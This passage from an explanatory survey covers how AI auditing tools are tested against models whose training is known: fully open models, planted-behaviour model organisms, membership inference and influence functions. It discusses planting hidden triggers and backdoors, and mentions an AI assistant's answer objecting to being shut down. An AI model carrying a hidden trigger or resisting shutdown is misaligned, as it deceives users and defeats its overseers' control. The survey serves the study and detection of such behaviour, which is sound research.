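# Testing AI auditing tools against models whose training is known

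## Auditing claims and the kinds of known answer they can be tested against

Auditing a language model means examining it to find out how it behaves, whether it has tendencies that ordinary use does not bring out, and what in its training produced them. An auditing claim is a statement about any of these. Developers audit their own models before release, and academic groups and independent evaluators audit them from outside.

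Most of these claims are hard to check. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who concludes that a chatbot picked up a habit from a certain dataset has nothing to compare the conclusion with. Developers often can't check such claims either because, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Testing an auditing tool therefore takes a model for which somebody already has the answer, or ground truth, from a source other than the tool. Fully open models provide this because their developers release the training data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model. Model organisms provide it because researchers deliberately train them to have a particular behaviour, and so know what a tool should find before they test it.

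### How training produces a model

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes when making a prediction from a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

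Training runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fully open models that were first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text and documents. Mid-training then continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

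Post-training makes it one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

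where $\pi$ gives probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_0$ under the checkpoint it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Only the contrast between the two responses counts. Anything that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones can therefore shape the model, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, has the model generate its own answers and makes the ones that score well more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

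The order of training stages is a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, where reinforcement learning comes before DPO, and of an Olmo 3 variant that goes from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. Unlike with a fully open model, anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer keeps the training data private.

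Researchers often modify a finished model with low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them, so a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. So many model organisms are LoRA models because training them takes few resources.

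### Four claims about one habit

An auditor who suspects that an assistant favours one company's products could make four claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Claim | In the example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour claim: the model does X | The assistant recommends the company's products more than their merits explain | When identical products swap names, the company's share is no larger than its rivals' |
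| Data claim: data Y caused X | Preference pairs that praise the company produced the habit | After retraining without those pairs, the habit is as strong as before |
| Feature claim: internal feature Z carries X | One pattern in the activations drives the recommendations | Suppressing the pattern leaves the recommendations as they were |
| Absence claim: the model has no hidden behaviour | The assistant does not secretly favour the company | One kind of prompt reliably brings the favouritism out |

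Anyone with access to a model can count its answers to test a claim about its behaviour, but the count means little without a comparison. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models ten skincare products with the same rating, price, review count and description. One had a real brand name and nine had invented ones, so a model with no brand preference would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials. This shows a very strong preference for a familiar name, but it is not evidence that a model favours one company over another, which would have to be tested with real rival brands.

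*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) has a comparison closer to the example. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's own Claude in 92% of answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. Models do not always favour their maker's products, since Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other developers' models did. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, so a claim about a model's behaviour needs to specify the prompts it covers. Across 102 models and 42 product categories, a model asked to name a brand gave its own most common answer 89% of the time. When asked which brand it would pick after making recommendations, it chose that brand only 31% of the time.

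Data claims are harder to test, as Parikh's results show. In three open training pipelines, the probability of choosing the brand that models generally pick over the one they generally name rose at the DPO stage, by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. The preference data hardly mentions those brands, so praise for them is unlikely to explain the rise. Among the requests for product advice found in a search of 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, the preferred response named the picked brand three times and the rejected response named it once. Parikh suspects that the rise came from the models that judged which responses were better, and in one pipeline the picks did move 8 points towards the judge's own favourites (90% interval 2 to 14). The stage is not quite certain either, because in the smallest Olmo 3 model the shift appears at DPO in the probabilities but only at reinforcement learning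 in sampled answers.

An auditor who searches the data for the company's name could therefore miss the cause. In the extreme case, subliminal learning, a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes only number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them sometimes expresses a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which would make it less of a concern for fully fine-tuned models.

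Feature claims need white-box tools, which read or change a model's weights or activations. Three are common enough to define here.

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label the features, typically by looking at the text that switches each one on.
- The logit lens applies the model's final word-prediction step to activations from an earlier layer, which gives a list of the words those activations already point towards. If the company's name ranks high on a prompt that mentions no brand, that is a lead.
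- A steering vector is a direction in the activations, often the average difference between two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding it while the model generates text pushes the output one way.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders provide correlational evidence. To support a feature claim, an auditor has to turn the feature down and check whether the favouritism disappears while the model's other behaviour stays the same. If the favouritism persists, the feature may still contribute to it, because the network may represent the same preference in several places.

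No number of clean tests can prove that a model lacks a habit. If the habit shows up on a share $p$ of some pool of prompts, then $n$ prompts drawn at random all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A thousand clean answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 0.3% in that pool. This limit does not apply to prompts outside the pool, such as ones that mention a particular trade fair.

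*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger in some kinds of classifier by tampering with the randomness of training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the trigger, even with access to the weights and the training data, but this full-access result covers only specific algorithms that are far simpler than a language model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of the training data. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggers from other inputs, then a defender who has $m$ such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, with the same error rates. Such an attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is both effective and impossible to reconstruct.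 However, an auditor who is trying to establish that no trigger exists does not have a stock of triggers to learn from.

### From saliency maps to model organisms

Testing interpretation tools against known answers began with image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had randomised or which they had trained on shuffled labels. Two popular methods produced nearly the same maps when the weights were random, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that one of the two passes when the test uses purpose-built tasks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks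 with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier, for instance by teaching it to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. They then asked people to identify the triggers from the output of nine tools. Each question had eight options, and no single tool got people above 50% correct. In August 2023 researchers at Anthropic proposed the same approach for language models in the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which called for deliberately building examples of the most worrying failures because there was almost no strong evidence of them in the wild.

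### Where a known answer can come from

**A released record of the training data** lets anyone check whether a text was in the data, how often, and at which stage. This can refute some claims about what a model learned from, since a document that was never in the data taught the model nothing. It cannot confirm such a claim, because a document can be in the data without having caused the behavior in question. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which searches 4.6 trillion training tokens for word-for-word matches with a model's output, and they warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output. Developers often act without establishing a cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, reports removing instructions that mentioned a date cutoff because they correlated with bad behavior, such as inventing cutoff dates. That may well have been the right decision, but the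 correlation does not show what effect the instructions had.

**Text inserted at random.** When a model memorises a sentence from natural data, it can be hard to tell whether it did so because the sentence occurred often or because it is simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoid this confounding in *Hubble* by inserting text at random. They pretrained models in pairs, a standard one and a "perturbed" one trained in the same way except for added book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomised which texts were inserted and how many times each appeared, from once up to 256 times, and used the texts left out as controls. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus.

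Because the insertions were assigned at random, differences in what the model memorised are effects of the insertions. When the added texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, which shows directly that a text can be in the training data without influencing the model. An auditor could insert praise for an invented company in the same way. But the method measures the effect of inserted text, and no one knows how to insert a preference that builds up from thousands of scattered, unremarkable documents. Memorising a text is also very different from behaving in line with it. When *Hubble* inserted questions from one reasoning test as multiple choice and then posed them as fill-in-the-blank, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never seen.

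**A planted behaviour.** Researchers know what the model does because they trained it to. They can add the behaviour by training a finished model further (post-hoc planting), or by changing the data for one of the original training stages and rerunning that stage (integrated planting). For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours, including some with a habit of self-promotion. If a tool doesn't report the planted behaviour, researchers can be certain that it missed something real. To measure the rate of false alarms, they can run the same tool on a clean control, which is a model trained in the same way but without the behaviour.

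The known answer covers only the behaviour trained into the model, so an auditor who reports something else may have found a real side effect of the training. It does not include the internal feature that carries the behaviour, because nobody trained that feature in directly. A claim about a model organism's internal features therefore still needs an intervention to support it.

The larger doubt is whether planted behaviours resemble ones that arise on their own. Casper and colleagues warned that trojans tend to form unusually strong associations and may be much easier to find than real bugs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that white-box tools often worked less well on models made by integrated planting than on models made by post-hoc planting. Planting can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace,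 2026) describes organisms that show the intended behaviour but can no longer hold a normal conversation. Karvonen and colleagues took three white-box tools that had helped in audits of planted behaviours and tried them on behaviours that had arisen without planting. None of the tools helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would change the behaviour. The task also differed from the earlier audits, so the result does not show that planting made the difference, but it gives some reason to doubt that scores on model organisms carry over to ordinary models.

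**A counterfactual obtained by retraining.** The direct test of a data claim is to remove the data, retrain the model and see what changes. *Datamodels* (2022) developed this into a method for classifiers, which trains many models on random subsets of the data, fits a simple function that predicts the outcome from which examples were present, and checks its predictions against new training runs. In the favouritism example, the auditor would drop the suspect preference pairs, rerun DPO and compare the model's recommendations with those of a model trained without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows how much the results vary with the seed alone.

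If deleting the suspect pairs removes the habit and the random deletion does not, the pairs were necessary for it, at least with that training recipe and starting checkpoint. If the habit survives both deletions, the auditor's claim is false as stated, although the pairs might still have been enough to produce the habit alone, since other data could have produced it too.

Cost limits which training stages can be rerun. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end GPUs to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at rental prices. Pretraining and the stages that complete the base model took 47 of those days. Outsiders can more easily afford to rerun post-training, especially for smaller models. *WildTrace* (2026) reran all three post-training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using eight GPUs for DPO. Integrated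 planting also reruns training, but puts data in instead of taking it out. To give a small OLMo 2 model a taste for Italian food, Szablewski and colleagues rewrote some of its preference pairs and reran its DPO stage, so they knew exactly which changed examples had produced the preference.

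## What released training data can settle by itself

Looking something up in released training data takes far less compute than retraining a model. A lookup can settle whether a text was in the data, and it has been especially useful for showing that a method for examining models does not measure what people thought it measured.

### What the open projects release

Developers of open-weight models usually keep back the exact corpus, the order of the examples and the full training state. *Puro-2B* (2026) points out that an independent group cannot reconstruct the training run without these. Fully open projects publish most or all of them. The oldest suite still in wide use is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. According to *MoPe* (2023), Pythia's models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection from 22 mostly academic sources, and the release records the order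 of the training examples. The Pile also includes a held-out test split, which gives researchers similar texts that the models did not train on.

Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam for language models, according to *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, designed Olmicro as a modern successor to Pythia for researchers with modest hardware. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-GPU machine.

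Three other projects released models in the autumn of 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss model family that now accepts images and audio as well as text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents flow models, which turn noise into text instead of writing one token after another. These flow models reuse Olmo 3's pretraining data, so researchers can compare two kinds of model that learned from the same corpus.

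In the table, B stands for billion and T for trillion, and amounts of data are in tokens.

| Project | Models | Training data | Checkpoints and records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12B parameters, base models only | The Pile, about 300B | Checkpoints, order of examples, test split | *MoPe* |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T to 6.6T per model, plus SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning sets | Thousands of checkpoints, training logs | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
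| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3: 6T for pretraining, 100B for mid-training, 50B or 100B for long documents. Dolci: sets for each post-training stage | All intermediate checkpoints, training logs | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Hubble (2025) | 1B, 8B, base models only | 100B or 500B, with and without inserted text | Checkpoints, inserted texts and their counts | Wei and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 (2025–26) | 8B, 70B | 15T of text, then 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) of text, images and audio, plus SFT and preference sets | Major checkpoints, and one for each post-training stage | Xu and colleagues |
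| Instella-MoE (2026) | 16B, of which 2.8B work on each token | Data mixtures | Checkpoints from six stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| SwaFlow (2026) | Flow models at several scales | Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 386 full training states, exact order of the data | *SwaFlow* |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7B, base models only | 423B to 5.07T for pretraining, then 200B more | 1,707 checkpoints | Ai2 |

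An auditor has to search the mix of data that the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues release both their training mixes and the larger pools they drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining). They repeated the best web pages up to seven times and dropped many of the worst, so counting copies of a text in the pool gives the wrong number for how many copies the model trained on.

The order of the data can matter as much as the number of copies. Even a full record of OLMo 2's training would not give a single order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes running mid-training on the 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time with the data in a different random order, and averaging the resulting weights.

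Extra checkpoints sometimes allow a comparison without any new training. After releasing Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ettinger and colleagues resumed reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days, with more passes over the same dataset, and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1. An auditor who suspects that longer reinforcement learning produced some habit can compare the two models.

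### What is still missing

The largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces. So a lookup in released training data tests an auditing tool on a weaker model than the ones auditors worry about most.

Much of the open data also comes from models whose own training is secret. About 57 billion of Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. These sources include reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Anyone can read those traces, but outsiders can't look up what Gemini or QwQ learned from. If Olmo 3 inherited a habit from one of these models, outsiders couldn't follow it back past the traces.

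Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how much developers disclose about pretraining. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 criteria on average and at most 10, while the 14 fully open entries met 16.1 on average and at least 14. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because access to data and code helped determine both an entry's group and its score. No developer of an open-weight entry released enough to replicate its training data. The sample includes no closed models.

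Newer releases are not reliably better documented. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, but it met three new criteria and no longer met three others, including the one for documenting which other models it depends on. None of the 41 entries met the criterion for reporting overlap between the training data and test questions. This omission matters less for a fully open model, because anyone can search its training data for the questions.

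### How OLMoTrace finds a match

OLMoTrace, the tool that Liu and colleagues built for OLMo, searches 3.2 billion training documents in seconds. It is fast because they indexed the text in advance, listing every suffix of the training data in alphabetical order. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end.

Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". Its suffixes, sorted alphabetically, start with "cat", "mat", "on", "sat", "the cat" and "the mat". If a model writes "the cat slept", that phrase would sort between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the phrase, and here it is the first, which shares "the cat". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from any given position in the output. For an output of $L$ tokens and a corpus of $N$, the time needed grows with $L \log N$, whereas scanning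 the corpus would take time proportional to $N$.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the longest match from each position. Discard matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. Keep the most unusual matches. OLMoTrace multiplies together how common each token in the match is and keeps the $0.05L$ matches with the smallest products, which is 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
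3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each match, at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score for shared words, with the prompt and answer as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

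All five steps look for shared wording, which is weak evidence of influence. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. OLMoTrace finds the same line of working in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples and written the same thing because there is only one right answer. Influence functions address the causal question more directly by using gradients to estimate how much each example contributed, but Liu and colleagues considered that they would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

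The search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match in two, and the short pieces that remain occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

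When a model makes a judgment or states a preference, the part an auditor wants to explain may contain almost no text to match against the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Some of this difference is due to length, since a decision takes far fewer words than the reasoning before it. Still, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the matches about why the model decided as it did.

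### Political text in OLMo's fine-tuning data

A lookup by topic has a similar problem, as a check on the first-generation OLMo 7B shows. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, propose a way to find out what fine-tuning taught a model without seeing the data. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference into directions, ordered by size:

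$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed that layer's output most. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations whose activations pointed most strongly along it and the ten whose activations pointed most strongly the opposite way. GPT-5.1 then summarized, in at most ten words, what they had in common.

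OLMo's training data is public, so these labels could be compared with it. GPT-4o-mini sorted a sample of 3,000 examples from the SFT and DPO data by topic.

| Topic | Share of sampled data | Directions with a matching label |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 1.74% to 3.74% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4.84% to 7.74% | 15 |
| Poetry | 0.97% to 1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10% to 0.13% | 3 |
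| Emojis | 0.07% to 0.13% | 1 |

Political content was at least 13 times as common as Midjourney prompts, but only the prompts had matching directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that having data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. OLMo's mathematics results give this some support. Despite the share of mathematics in the data, it scored only 8.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

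Another explanation is that the base model may already have discussed politics the way the examples taught, leaving little to change. Or fine-tuning may have changed how it discussed politics, but in directions too small to make the list or under labels that did not contain the word. The lookup doesn't show which explanation is right. It also could hardly have counted against the method, because a match would support the method and a mismatch could mean that the data had no effect. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend behavioural tests as the main check. To find out whether the political examples had any effect, someone would have to fine-tune the model again without them.

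### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Released data is more decisive when a method makes a prediction about the data itself. Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data supposedly ends. *Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, tested whether models' knowledge extends that far. They collected successive dated versions of the same documents and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns the text high probability. If a model's perplexity on an encyclopedia article rises steadily after the 2019 version, then the model's effective cutoff for that article is about 2019, whatever date the developer gives.

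Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) found that models' effective cutoffs were often much older than their stated ones. Its explanation is that recent web crawls still contain many old pages, and that deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text, affects which versions of a page remain. For OLMo, the team could check this explanation by looking up which versions had gone into training. They ran the same measurement on closed models but had no training data to check it against.

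### Membership inference

When training data is closed, anyone who wants to know whether it included a particular document has to infer this from the model. Membership inference uses the model's behavior on a document to score how likely it is that the document was in the training data. Writers could use it to check whether a developer trained on their books, and evaluators could check whether a model was trained on the test questions.

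The simplest attack, as researchers call these methods, uses the loss, which is the average of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over the document's tokens $x_i$. A low loss suggests a member. Three common variants try to correct for text that is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it:

- Zlib divides the loss by the document's size after compression.
- Min-K% averages only over the least likely tokens, on the theory that a text the model has seen contains few big surprises.
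- Min-K%++ first compares each token's log-probability with what the model gives to the alternatives at that position.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member as more familiar than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

To test an attack, researchers need documents known to be members and non-members. WikiMIA, the benchmark that came with Min-K%, counted Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as members and newer ones as non-members. Attacks seemed to work well on it, but the two groups can be told apart without consulting the model, because newer articles mention newer events.

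Pythia's released splits made it possible to show that the membership inference attacks were detecting the age of the text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran one of them, Min-K%, on two sets of Wikipedia articles, one from the Pile's validation split and one written after 2023. Neither set was in Pythia's training data, so a real test of membership should have found no difference between them, but Min-K% separated them anyway.

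A fair test of membership inference compares members and non-members from the same random split. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested five attacks this way on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using text from seven of the Pile's sources. Wei and colleagues, summarizing the research, report that most methods do only marginally better than chance on such splits.

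Filtering can reintroduce differences between training and held-out text, even when the two were split at random. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) tests attacks on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a filtered version of the Pile's split, and includes a "blind" baseline that guesses membership from the text alone. On web pages, medical papers and Hacker News discussions, every attack had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53. On GitHub code, the attacks reached 0.79 to 0.85, but the blind baseline also reached 0.79.

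On the GitHub data, however, the attacks identified 31% to 60% of the members under a strict limit on false alarms, while the blind baseline identified none. This may be because programmers copy code, so the model saw some of it many times. The Pile's split can't show whether this is right because nobody controlled how often each text appeared.

### Hubble's random insertions

Hubble does control it. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs as well as the passages, biographies and test questions. They also inserted one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases and held back the other, to see which one the model would prefer. They assigned most texts at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts before training. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents, as if it had come from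 the web.

The core of the suite is eight models, covering every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and standard or perturbed data. The perturbed corpora contain the same inserted texts at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on the larger corpus memorised less at a given number of copies on nearly every task. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones. Frontier models are larger and also train on more text, and these differences have opposite effects on memorisation, so Hubble's figures don't apply to them directly.

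Timing also affects memorisation. Six extra models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the inserted texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. The models forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter, but memorised more from the last quarter than when the same texts were spread over the whole run. Two texts with identical counts can therefore have very different effects, and an auditor who knows only the counts can't tell which one the model retained.

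The standard models show what a model could have worked out without the inserted text. A standard model can guess the nationality in an invented biography fairly well from the name alone, because names and nationalities are correlated in ordinary text. A correct guess from the perturbed model is therefore weak evidence that it memorised the biography.

In another run, Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases that kept the facts but changed the wording. The 8-billion-parameter model then had to pick the missing fact from a list, with the rest of the biography in view. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. A model can evidently learn a fact from text that a search for the fact's exact wording would not find.

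Random assignment does not prevent every mistake. One of the inserted test sets, ELLie, contains groups of questions that share an opening sentence, and Wei and colleagues inserted questions from the same group different numbers of times, including zero. The perturbed models then got more than half of the supposedly unseen questions right, while the standard models got almost none. Because the unseen questions were too similar to the seen ones, Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie could not be used to measure the effect of repetition.

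Wei and colleagues set up 12 membership inference tests by pairing each of four models with three kinds of text. The models are the standard and perturbed versions at both sizes, all trained on 500 billion tokens. The texts are passages from little-read books, invented biographies and MMLU questions. Non-members come from the same source as members but were randomly assigned zero copies, so attacks can't identify them by date or style. Wei and colleagues report figures for nine of the tests, leaving out the three on the small standard model, where every attack should have an AUC of about 0.5. The table gives the AUC of the best of the four attacks for each reported test.

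| Model | Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B perturbed | Book passages | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 8B perturbed | Biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8B perturbed | MMLU questions | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1B perturbed | Book passages | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| 1B perturbed | Biographies | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
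| 1B perturbed | MMLU questions | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.681 | 0.887 | 1.000 |
| 8B standard | Book passages | 0.522 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| 8B standard | Biographies | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.523 | 0.505 | 0.516 |
| 8B standard | MMLU questions | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.495 |

The standard model saw none of these texts, so its results show how much scores can vary by chance alone. Its highest score is 0.545, the same as the large perturbed model's score on book passages it saw once. Min-K%++ was usually the strongest attack, but on passages with 256 copies its AUC was 0.949, while the plain loss attack's was 1.0.

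A text that the model saw only once can still have a measurable effect. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of the inserted tests. The smaller corpus probably helped, but averaging over many questions can also reveal an effect too small to show whether any one question was in the training data. If a single document may have appeared only once, a negative result from membership inference is almost no evidence that it was absent.

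## Tracing a behaviour to training examples, and checking the trace by retraining

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each one contributed to a given behaviour, whereas membership inference only tests whether a text was in the training data. A high attribution score implies that a model trained without the example would show less of the behaviour. Researchers check this by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model, and comparing the result with that of removing examples at random.

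In 2026 two teams ran retraining tests on OLMo models for behaviours that nobody had planted, and their results seem to conflict. One team removed most of a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 by deleting 8% of its preference data. The other deleted up to a quarter of a fine-tuning set for OLMo 3 and mostly did no better than random deletion.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example with calculus instead of retraining. Suppose a model's parameters $\theta$ minimise the average loss over $N$ training examples, and one example $z$ then gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

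$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient of this total is zero at the minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows that the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. By the chain rule, the loss on a test answer $q$ then changes at the rate

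$$I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ makes the answer $q$ more likely. Many papers drop the minus sign so that helpful examples get positive scores. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/N$.

The formula compares the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights with the direction that would make $q$ more likely. The inverse Hessian gives more importance to directions in which the training loss is flat, because the weights move easily along them.

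A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute it directly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters. It treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices:

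$$H_\ell\approx A_\ell\otimes S_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, $S_\ell$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of this product is the product of the two inverses, so the computer only has to invert the two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these have 17 million entries each, while the full matrix has 281 trillion. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the product but re-estimates its eigenvalues from the actual gradients.

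Other methods, such as LESS and TrackStar, save effort by projecting each gradient down to a much shorter list of numbers, which researchers can store and compare with many different queries.

Grosse and colleagues searched for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. The scene seems a plausible source of the answer, but nobody retrained the model without it to check.

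Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match actual retraining poorly. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the change to the training data is tiny. In practice, the scores estimate roughly how the finished model would shift if it were trained a little more on one example while its weights and other predictions stayed close to where they were. They probably miss any larger changes the example caused during training. The study also covered only pretrained models, some of each network's layers, and a fraction of the pretraining data.

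### Scores from activations and from a judge

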